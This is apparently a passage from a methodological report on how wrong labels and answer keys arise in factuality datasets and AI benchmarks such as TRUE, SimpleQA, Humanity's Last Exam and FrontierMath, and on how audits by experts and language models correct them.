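An adjudicator is someone outside the original group who decides disputed claims. Suppose three graders label 1,000 claims with the same mix of easy and hard ones as in the voting example. They disagree on 444, and a majority vote gets 800 of the 1,000 right. An adjudicator who is right on 85% of the disputed claims would raise that to 882. Even a perfect adjudicator would reach only 949, because all three graders made the same mistake on the other 51 claims, so the adjudicator would never see them.

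A single adjudicator can introduce a new systematic error, because one person's outdated belief or strict reading affects every disputed claim on that subject. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) limited the senior expert's influence by keeping the original label in ambiguous cases unless clear evidence called for a change. This rule stops an adjudicator from imposing a personal preference, but it also preserves wrong labels when the evidence against them is weak.

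A panel has several experts settle each case together, which makes it the most expensive option. Its value is clearest in medicine. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The majority vote of their independent grades caught 88.1% of the cases they judged moderate or worse after discussion. They identified the rest only through discussion, perhaps because one specialist could point out a small sign that the others had missed. The comparison treats the panel's final verdict as the truth, so it can't show how often the specialists talked one another into a mistake.

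*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) used a procedure that required less work. Two specialists graded each disputed image independently. If they still disagreed after three attempts, a senior specialist decided alone. The team also skipped disputes between "no disease" and "mild disease", because they didn't affect whether a patient needed a referral. A factuality project could likewise skip disputes that don't change its score, such as whether a false claim is also ridiculous.

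Panels make the most sense for the few labels that affect many results. For example, an error in the answer key of an expert-written test such as Humanity's Last Exam can cause every model that takes the test to be misgraded.

### Labelling from scratch or judging a proposed label

An adjudicator can label the claim from scratch or decide whether a proposed label is right. Judging a proposed label is usually faster, as it was for the specialists in *DeepFact*, but seeing the label first can bias the adjudicator toward it.

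*Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) made an early case for having people judge proposed answers. It studied entity linking, in which a person or program matches names in a text to the right Wikipedia pages. Mechanical Turk workers could accept, change or remove each link. The links came from two automatic systems and from the datasets' own gold labels.

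The workers accepted nearly all the systems' links, and often accepted them at a higher rate than the gold links. The same systems had scored much worse under the usual method, which required an exact match with the gold label. The gold labels also omitted between 10% and 70% of the links that workers accepted, depending on the dataset.

The high acceptance rates don't prove that the links were right. Ding, Botzer and Weninger themselves point to the "default effect", people's tendency to accept an option they are given. No group labelled the same texts from scratch, so the experiment can't separate correct links from wrong ones that workers accepted.

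Later work supports this worry. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that people labelling objects in images tend to confirm a proposed category, partly because clear cases are common and the labellers settle into a rhythm. The project reduced the problem by mixing objects from all categories and not proposing a category. Shi and colleagues give two examples in which all three unaided workers were right and all three workers who saw an AI system's answers were wrong.

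In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators left only 24.2% of an AI system's proposed video labels unchanged. The paper acknowledges that seeing the proposals may still have pulled the annotators' labels closer to them.

AI judges are also prone to anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw a wrong earlier label. A warning removed the drop. Warnings seem less reliable with people, since the crowd workers at Google DeepMind read one and still followed the AI system's mistakes.

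The layout of the task may matter too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that people correct fewer proposed labels when a correction takes extra work, and that the first few labels they see affect how much they trust the rest. An organiser can guard against both by requiring a source whether the grader accepts or rejects a label, and by shuffling the order. Proposed labels are a good way to find oversights with little effort, but labels for measuring error rates should come from people who worked from scratch.

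### A procedure for adjudicators

These steps combine the safeguards above:

1. Hide who chose each label, how many people chose it and whether any of them was an AI system.
2. Ask the adjudicator for a provisional label based on the claim and its date, after a short search.
3. Show the evidence for both sides in random order, and count copies of the same page as one source.
4. Have the adjudicator check whether a later date, a correction or a different reading of the claim explains the conflict.
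5. Allow "cannot be settled", and separate claims that lack evidence from those whose wording is ambiguous.
6. Record the final label, the deciding passage and a one-sentence reason.
7. Mix in a random sample of unanimous labels without marking them.

Step 5 affects the direction of the errors. Wilde and colleagues had graders mark ambiguous claims true, which makes scores easy to calculate but hides which claims were ambiguous. A separate label lets later users decide how to count those claims.

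A sample of the unanimous labels is worth checking, even though they look safe. In the example with three graders, they agreed on 556 claims and were wrong on 51, so a random check of 100 of those claims would find about nine mistakes. Unanimous labels may be wrong in real projects too. In *EJAI* (2026), an AI judge flagged 18 claims that a second AI judge had passed, and both human raters had accepted 15 of them. The flags don't prove the humans wrong, especially since 11 of the 15 involved the same issue about a claim's scope, but a third person could settle that issue quickly.

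Agreement between graders can be a poor guide to which labels need checking. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician regraded 20 medical facts that two language models had rated for importance. The clinician matched the dataset's rating on seven of the eight facts the models had disagreed about, but on only seven of the 12 they had agreed about. The sample is tiny and the original graders were language models, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

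Adjudicators may recognise the unanimous claims if all the evidence points one way. To prevent this, the organiser can have someone search for the best evidence against each unanimous label before the claim goes into the batch. That search might also find a page that every grader missed.

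## Finding wrong labels in published factuality datasets

Audits of published factuality datasets have found wrong labels on between about 3% and 21% of items, depending on the dataset. Most recent audits use language models to flag suspicious labels, and people then decide whether the label or the models are wrong. In some datasets the original graders' mistakes were mostly rejecting statements that the sources supported, while in others they were mostly overlooking errors. Many of the wrong labels found this way are really wrong, but letting models choose which labels to recheck can still raise the scores of similar models.

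### How a model-flagged audit works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Several language models label every item again, without any training on the dataset.
2. The organiser combines their verdicts and flags the items where the models confidently favour a different label.
3. People regrade the flagged items in random order, without seeing the original label or the models' verdict.
4. The organiser corrects the wrong labels and removes or marks the items that people can't settle.

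In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used ordinary classifiers to flag labels that looked improbable, then showed each flagged item to five Mechanical Turk workers. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, which implied that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

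That count included ambiguous items as well as errors. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the original label, even if they didn't agree on another one. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 725 labels counted as errors, but a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of them.

### Wrong labels in four TRUE datasets

TRUE is a collection of 11 datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Nahum and colleagues audited 160 items from each of four:

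| Dataset | Type of text | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016. The reply was "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was "inconsistent".

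The rates are rough because they come from only 160 items per dataset. Allowing for sampling error, Nahum and colleagues put the rate for each full dataset at no less than 15.8% for BEGIN, 11.6% for MNBM, 4.4% for VitaminC and 3.0% for PAWS. The true rates could be higher, because the audit can't find errors that the models share with the original graders.

These errors occurred despite good agreement between annotators. BEGIN had a reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, and MNBM had a reported Fleiss's kappa of about 0.70. Anyone choosing a dataset by its published agreement would have had little reason to suspect that a fifth or a sixth of its labels were wrong.

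The models' confidence helped identify which labels to recheck. Across the four datasets, the original label was wrong in about 46% of the disagreements, and in more than two-thirds of those where the models' combined confidence was above 95%. An organiser with little money should therefore start with the most confident disagreements, although stopping there would miss many errors.

Ordinary crowd workers could not have done the rechecking. The majority label from three Mechanical Turk workers matched the corrected label little more often than chance. Workers who labelled more items did better, perhaps because they learned or because careful workers stayed longer, but even they were less accurate than the models. These workers had only minimal qualifications, so the result is weak evidence about trained workers.

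Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models tested. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and its ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a consistent text a higher score than an inconsistent one, went from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on other items from the same four datasets, fell from second to eighth. It may have ranked higher before the correction because it had learned to repeat the graders' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues had seen something similar with images, where larger models reproduced more of the wrong labels than smaller ones.

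Nahum and colleagues also cleaned the training data, this time without human checks. They either removed the flagged items or switched their labels to match the models' answers. When they did this only for high-confidence flags, the small models they trained improved by up to 4%, and switching worked better than removing. Doing the same to random items brought no such gain. But they had used the same group of models to choose which test labels to recheck, so some of the improvement may come from the small models learning to give the same answers as that group.

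### Separating errors from ambiguity

Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and separated wrong labels from ambiguous ones. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and the label is "attributable" if the document supports the statement and "not attributable" otherwise.

At least one of four language models disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. Another model then checked whether the reasoning behind each disagreement was complete, logical and faithful to the document, which left 344 items for people to read. Two researchers read each one:

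| Finding | Items | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

This recheck was not blind, because the researchers saw the model's reasoning and had to say whether it was correct and whether any point was debatable. Persuasive reasoning had misled crowd workers at Google DeepMind, and it could also have affected this recheck. The two researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they reviewed many of their disagreements again before settling the categories.

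The percentages also don't describe the original benchmarks, because software had already discarded about 42% of the statements before the audit. It removed those that seemed ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it's unclear what "this" refers to. The 159 ambiguous items are those the filter missed.

Seo and colleagues sorted them by the main cause of the ambiguity:

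| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document says "H₂O" and the statement says "water" |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The statement rounds a figure in the document |
| Other | 2.5% | |

An item can be ambiguous in more than one way. The research team counted the "Red Devils" story as a knowledge case because the document doesn't explain the nickname, but readers also have to work out from the context which club "United" refers to.

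Clearer instructions could settle many of these cases in advance. If the guidelines specify whether graders may look up a nickname or accept a rounded number, two careful graders should reach the same label. Without such a rule, the choice can differ between benchmarks, and combining them mixes labels made under different standards.

The team put the 159 ambiguous items into a set called GrayFacts and the remaining 1,590, with corrected labels, into one called ClearFacts.

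### Corrections and removals in ClearFacts

The cleaning changed the balance of labels. Seo and colleagues report 869 "not attributable" and 872 "attributable" items before cleaning, and 693 and 897 afterwards. The starting counts for the individual benchmarks add up to slightly more, 873 and 876, which matches the overall total of 1,749. Most of the change came from removing items, so the drop of about 180 "not attributable" items does not mean that the original graders wrongly rejected that many statements.

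The paper doesn't report the split between correction and removal. It can be worked out from the models' scores on GrayFacts and the share of those items that each model called attributable:

| | Not attributable | Attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 873 | 876 |
| Removed as ambiguous | −139 | −20 |
| Corrected to "attributable" | −79 | +79 |
| Corrected to "not attributable" | +38 | −38 |
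| After cleaning | 693 | 897 |

Removal accounts for 139 of the 180 lost "not attributable" labels, and correction accounts for a net 41. Of the 117 corrected labels, 79 (68%) were false alarms, in which graders had rejected a supported statement. The other 38 were misses, in which they had accepted an unsupported one.

The number of "not attributable" items fell from 47 to 21 in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, but rose from 45 to 47 in SciFact. An organiser therefore can't assume that graders in a new dataset err in the same direction as those in an earlier one.

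Cleaning also changed the ranking of automatic checkers. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine, although its macro F1 score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second as its score went from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck finished only half a point behind fourth place, so its exact rank means little. The more substantial change is that it went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind.

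More than half of that change seems to come from removing the 159 ambiguous items. The published figures imply that MiniCheck matched the original label on 60 of them and o1 on only 15, so removing them eliminated 99 apparent mistakes by MiniCheck and 144 by o1. The labels were evenly balanced, which makes macro F1 close to ordinary accuracy, and by that approximation the removals alone would have put o1 about two points ahead.

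On GrayFacts, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, lower than the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous items. How they selected the items probably also explains much of the result. An item could enter GrayFacts only if a leading model had contradicted its label, so models that reason like the ones that flagged it were bound to score badly.

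### Rechecking SciFact, ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench

Huang and colleagues, who had found that specialists made many mistakes on hidden test items, also looked for wrong labels in three older datasets. They ran their automatic checker, DeepFact-Eval, on part of each one and had people review the disagreements:

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disputed | What the recheck found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 12 labels didn't match their own evidence. Of the other 17, experts sided with the dataset on 6 and the checker on 4, and couldn't settle 7 |
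| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 sentences contained nothing to check. In a sample of 30 from the other 76, experts sided with the checker on 28 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers judged that 32 disputes probably came from wrong or doubtful labels |

The SciFact result is the easiest to interpret because that dataset stores the sentences behind each label. One claim, that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", was originally labeled "supported". In the stored evidence, common variants of the gene showed no convincing link, but a rare variant was more frequent among patients, so the evidence doesn't justify the broader claim.

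Huang and colleagues estimate that the checker's accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%, not the 84.6% it scored against the original labels. Their estimate is generous because they count the checker as right on all 12 claims whose evidence didn't match the label, although a label can be correct even when its evidence is poor. They also assume that the checker was right on 40% of the claims that experts couldn't settle. Counting only the four disputes that experts decided in the checker's favour would give 86.7%.

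In ExpertQA, the experts regraded 30 of the 76 disputed claims without seeing either label and found the dataset's label wrong in 28. If that rate held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 labels would be wrong. One specialist had accepted the claim that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk", although many such databases can save to disk.

That 35% is not an error rate for ExpertQA as a whole, because the researchers chose 100 claims that specialists had called "definitely correct" and 100 they had called "definitely incorrect", from four groups of subjects. The full dataset has a different mix. The experts who regraded the claims could also use AI tools, which may have made some of the same mistakes as the checker. And because ExpertQA doesn't include reasons for its labels, nobody could see why the first specialist had chosen each one.

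The Factcheck-Bench recheck is the weakest of the three because the people who built the checker also judged the disputes. Some labels are clearly wrong, such as the one that marks as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Other disputes are over matters of opinion, such as whether China's Olympic success since the 1980s has been "remarkable". The reported totals also conflict. If the checker had been right on 32 of the 36 disputes, its accuracy would have risen from 82% to 98%, but the paper's main text gives 93%.

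### Errors that the first graders missed

Audits can also find that the original annotators were too lenient. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had described the factual errors in news summaries. The original annotators had marked 1,150 of them inconsistent with the article and 500 consistent.

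The researchers first rewrote the descriptions so that each covered a single error, and discarded summaries that were almost entirely invented. They then asked GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, even if some were false, and judged the suggestions themselves. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original annotations covered at most about three-quarters of the errors now known.

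Of the 500 supposedly consistent summaries, 128 contained errors. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries from the whole set because they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right. One of them said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had "left" the International Space Station, while the article said that "the time came for his departure". After these changes, 284 of the 500 still counted as consistent.

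The opposite mistake was rare. In a sample of 400 summaries marked inconsistent, the original annotators had described 655 errors, and only 21 of these turned out not to be errors.

Finding every error in a summary is harder than judging one statement, which may explain why the first annotators missed so many. However, Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked the model to look for errors, so its suggestions could reveal errors the annotators had missed but not correct statements they had wrongly flagged. The reviewers also saw each suggestion before judging it and may have accepted some too readily. Two people independently reviewed the suggestions for 150 summaries and agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

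The study also found that, for all four models tested, the most common kind of missed error was a detail that is true but absent from the source. For example, a summary might correctly name the asteroid Ryugu when the article says only that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the model caught 88.1% of the replacements. It had apparently passed the original details because they matched its background knowledge.

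This blind spot matters for any audit of whether a document supports a claim. Models will seldom flag a label when a grader has wrongly accepted a detail that is true but missing from the document. They may also flag labels where a grader correctly rejected such a detail, and a reviewer who knows the fact could be tempted to agree with the flag. The audit could then make some datasets look stricter than they are.

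### SimpleQA and TruthfulQA

Some datasets consist of questions with reference answers, so one wrong reference answer can lower every model's score. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, had more safeguards than most. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how one trainer wrote each question and answer, and a second answered it independently. The team kept the question only if the answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

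A third trainer then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the team examined each one:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| The automatic grader was mistaken | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or reference answer had a real problem | 28 |

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. Common problems included ambiguous questions, such as one about the distance between two cities, which didn't specify whether by road or by air. In other cases, reputable sources disagreed. Some questions had more than one right answer, such as one about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition, since it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

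An advantage of this check was that no model chose which questions to review. But Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken article, the check would have missed the error.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking for conflicting sources. The source check started with 1,218 questions. Using models with web search and the original reference pages, they removed 101 questions with ambiguous wording or conflicting answers and 44 whose numerical answers didn't agree closely enough. They also corrected some answers and sources.

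The 145 removals are 12% of the 1,218 questions, which is probably higher than the error rate across SimpleQA. When earlier steps required a choice between questions, the team had favoured those that three leading models all got wrong, and questions with faulty reference answers are especially likely to meet that condition. But even if none of the other 3,108 questions had a problem, the 145 would be 3.4% of the original set, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate.

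Scores rose as the team corrected the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score went from 54.0 to 56.5 after the source check, then to 58.4 once the team accepted a range for numerical answers, such as the longitude of Lilongwe, instead of one exact figure. The team then removed some of the easiest questions to make the test harder, which lowered the score to 55.6.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reports that a person who answered questions without seeing the reference answers had 6% of their answers marked false. It estimates that people would disagree with 2–6% of its evaluations and warns that this could explain very small differences between models.

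### The risk of letting models choose what to recheck

Critics can object that these audits use models to correct the data that is then used to judge models. If models select which labels to dispute and generate the arguments, the corrected labels may simply reflect the answers models tend to give.

The best evidence against the strong form of this objection comes from labels that experts produced before the audit, so the models couldn't have influenced them. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries that both crowd workers and experts rated from 1 to 5 for factual consistency and three other qualities. Nahum and colleagues compared the crowd's ratings with those of two language models. Where the crowd and the models differed by more than one point, the experts' rating was usually closer to the models', regardless of how confident the models were. But most of the ratings concern writing quality,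 so the result is only partly about facts.

Checks done by people alone have also found errors. The third trainer at OpenAI found faulty questions in SimpleQA without a model selecting which ones to check. People rejected many of the models' challenges to labels, including more than half of those in the TRUE datasets.

There is little sign that the audits favoured particular companies' models. Seo and colleagues excluded from their ranking the four models that had flagged items. Among the rest, four models came from the same families as three of the flagging models (OpenAI's models and those built on Llama), and they gained about 11 points on average from the cleaning. Four Claude and Qwen models, which had no relatives in the flagging group, gained about 11.5. In the TRUE audit, GPT-4o's ROC AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 although it had not helped to flag items. However, its close relative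 GPT-4 had helped to flag them.

The objection is stronger when it concerns habits that all large models share. Removing ambiguous items only when a model disputes their labels deletes the models' apparent mistakes but keeps the ambiguous items on which models happened to match the label. Scores then rise even if nobody corrects a label. Models' tendency to accept true but undocumented details would have a similar effect, because errors that all the models overlook would stay out of the answer key, and a checker that found them would lose points.

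An auditor can limit these effects by checking a random sample of undisputed labels for both errors and ambiguity, and by using models outside the ranking to flag items. The auditor should also publish scores on the original labels, on the corrected labels with ambiguous items, and on the corrected labels without them. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first both before and after cleaning, so its lead doesn't depend on how they treated the disputed items, but MiniCheck's second place does.

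## Checking the answer keys of expert-written tests

As with SimpleQA, one wrong entry in the answer key of an expert-written test can lower every model's score. Reviewers have corrected large parts of two of the hardest such tests, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, and models scored higher on both afterwards. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam probably arose partly because its organisers wanted questions that models had failed. A model that answers correctly still "fails" a question if the answer key is wrong, so this criterion favours faulty questions.

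### How one wrong answer affects every model

When a crowd worker misjudges a claim, the mistake affects one answer from one model. An expert writes the answer key before any model takes the test, and software then uses it to grade every model on every run, so averaging over many runs doesn't reduce an error in the key.

Suppose 20% of the reference answers are wrong, and no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A perfect model would score only 80%. A model that is right on 90% of the questions would score 72%, and one that is right on 60% would score 48%, so a real gap of 30 points would shrink to 24. The better model still comes first, but it might not if most of the wrong reference answers were in its best subject. A model that has learned the same mistake as the expert would gain points for it.

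### The first checks of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected them from expert contributors, who had to check that leading models got each question wrong. Reviewers then rated the questions. Under their instructions, each question should have one objectively correct answer, but reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

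In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human experts and its own software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points.

One question is how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed glass container of medicine, remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring an ampule's contents to be used immediately. Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer in the key is oganesson. Scientists have made only about five atoms of it and predict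 that it would be a solid. The answer is arguably wrong, though the correct one depends on what counts as a gas and as part of the Earth.

FutureHouse may have been too strict on a third question, about what adult snakeflies eat. The answer in the key is nectar, and the contributor mentioned several papers that recorded this. FutureHouse found no such record for snakeflies, although it found some for related insects. A failed search is weaker evidence against an answer than a source that contradicts it.

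The test's developers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and had reported by September 2025 that experts disagreed with about 18% of them. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% could therefore come from how many experts must object, although the two reviews also covered different questions.

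### The two-stage review in HLE-Verified

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts separately judged each question, its reference answer and the contributor's reasoning. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided which questions to accept as they stood, and accepted 668.

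The second stage covered questions that seemed repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the reasoning and finally to the answer. Models could suggest further corrections, but in-house experts chose the final version and rejected any repair that changed what the question was meant to test. This stage produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because settling them would have required unusual assumptions, outside references or knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

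The share of reference answers that were wrong is lower than 73%. Even among the 1,832 questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers considered about half of the answers valid. They also accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so some good questions probably ended up in the uncertain group.

A repaired question didn't necessarily have a wrong answer. Sometimes the team corrected only the contributor's reasoning, which doesn't affect scores. In other cases the question itself was faulty. One chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so it had no consistent solution. In computer science, 95% of the faults in question statements were errors of notation or terminology.

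Some answers really were wrong, though. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that a target model accepts or rejects. Test-takers had to say how often the target accepts the proposals if the draft and target are the same model. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently from one calculation to another. Zhai and colleagues corrected this to exactly 100%, since the question was about the method and not the hardware.

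The biology and medicine questions allow a closer comparison with FutureHouse's figure of 29%. The reviewers judged the answers invalid for 38% of those that failed the first stage. If questions in these subjects passed that stage as often as questions in the test as a whole, about 28% of all their answers were wrong, but their actual pass rate could be quite different.

### What the corrections did to scores

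Zhai and colleagues tested models on the questions without images, before and after the corrections. The last column below follows from the others and shows each model's approximate score on the questions that the team did not change:

| Model | Whole test, before and after | Changed questions, before and after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 19% → 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 20% → 50% | 46% |
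| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 14% → 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 14% → 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 14% → 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 8% → 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 8% → 43% | 24% |

The paper describes the overall rise as 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. The models stayed in the same order, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 was 7 points behind Gemini before the corrections and 5 afterwards. Qwen gained about as much as the others, so there is no sign that the team favoured its own company's model. The original scores for Qwen and Claude Opus 4.5 are identical to two decimal places, both overall and on the changed questions, so one of those rows may contain a copying error.

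The gains also show what share of the questions had a change that could affect scores. If a model's results on the other questions stayed the same, dividing its overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives that share. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which implies a share of 26%. The gains of four other models imply almost exactly the same figure. The team repaired 46% of all questions, so it probably changed only the reasoning in about two-fifths of the repaired ones.

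Some of the rise in scores may not be real. The software that proposed repairs was given earlier answers from models, and the in-house experts saw how models' answers compared with the key. This information could have shifted the corrected answers toward the answers models tend to give. A new group of experts could test this by answering a random sample of the changed questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer.

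### Why selecting for failure keeps wrong answers

FutureHouse blames the errors on the reward for writing questions that models fail. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the questions whose reference answers are right:

- Of the 950 questions with correct reference answers, models fail 190.
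- Of the 50 with wrong reference answers, models "fail" all 50, because even a correct answer doesn't match the key.

If the organisers keep only the failures, they have 240 questions, and 50 of those, or 21%, have wrong answers. More generally, if w is the share of submitted answers that are wrong and a is the models' accuracy on the other questions, the share after selection is:

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

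The effect gets stronger as models improve:

| Models' accuracy on questions with correct reference answers | Share of wrong answers after selection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

The formula assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the expert. If they did so on 10% of the questions with wrong reference answers, the share in the main example would fall only from 21% to 19%.

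Careful review after selection can bring the error rate from 21% back to 5%, but reviewers would need to catch 40 of the 50 wrong answers without rejecting any correct ones. That is a lot to expect when they don't have to check reasoning that takes more than five minutes to verify.

The reward may also make contributors' own answers worse. Someone whose question is too easy may keep adding twists until the models fail, and a twist can make a question misleading instead of difficult. FutureHouse thinks this produced many trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers.

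The scores in *HLE-Verified* fit the selection explanation. Questions had to defeat the models to enter the test, so an easy question could get in if its reference answer was wrong. Once corrected, the questions with wrong answers should therefore be easier than the rest. All seven models did score higher on the corrected questions than on the others, and the weakest model had the largest gap (43% versus 24%).

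This evidence isn't conclusive, since corrections biased toward models' answers would produce the same pattern. The other questions also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers that lower scores. A direct test would compare error rates between submissions that models failed and those they answered correctly.

### FrontierMath version 2

Answer keys should be easier to keep free of errors in mathematics, because experts can prove their answers. FrontierMath is a set of original math problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, other experts reviewed them, and a program compares each model's final answer with the key. The first full version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 at research level in Tier 4. Epoch had people review a random sample a second time, and these reviewers found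 errors in about one problem in 20.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review. A month later it released version 2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 |
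|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The corrections and removals affected 147 problems, or 42%. That is more than the AI-assisted review had flagged, so the later work either found more errors or counted less serious ones. Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

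The earlier second reviews found errors in only about one problem in 20, probably because the reviewers missed many errors or defined them more narrowly.

Version 2 changed both problem statements and the procedures for evaluating answers, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Epoch's release notes don't say how many errors were in the answers and how many in the problem statements. A smaller correction from January 2026 shows why the difference matters. While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth about two points on the 48 private problems in that tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains how the team dealt with them:

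- In one case, the program that grades answers was at fault. Epoch regraded the answers it had stored and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had been right.
- In the other, the problem statement was wrong. The stored answers were no use, because the models had been solving a different problem. Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

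An organiser who has kept the models' answers can easily regrade them when a reference answer is wrong. Correcting a faulty statement in the test requires running the models again, and some older ones may no longer be available.

A model can also lose points for correctly solving the problem it was given if that problem was misstated. Epoch found a misstated problem in its public sample and noted that several models had correctly answered the version they saw. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that a reader noticed a nonsensical formula in another public problem and that the problem's author confirmed the mistake. Keeping most problems private stops models from learning the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors like these.

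Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose in version 2 while the rankings stayed similar. At its launch, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported records of 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version. The corrections can't explain the whole difference, because Fable 5 is also newer and stronger.

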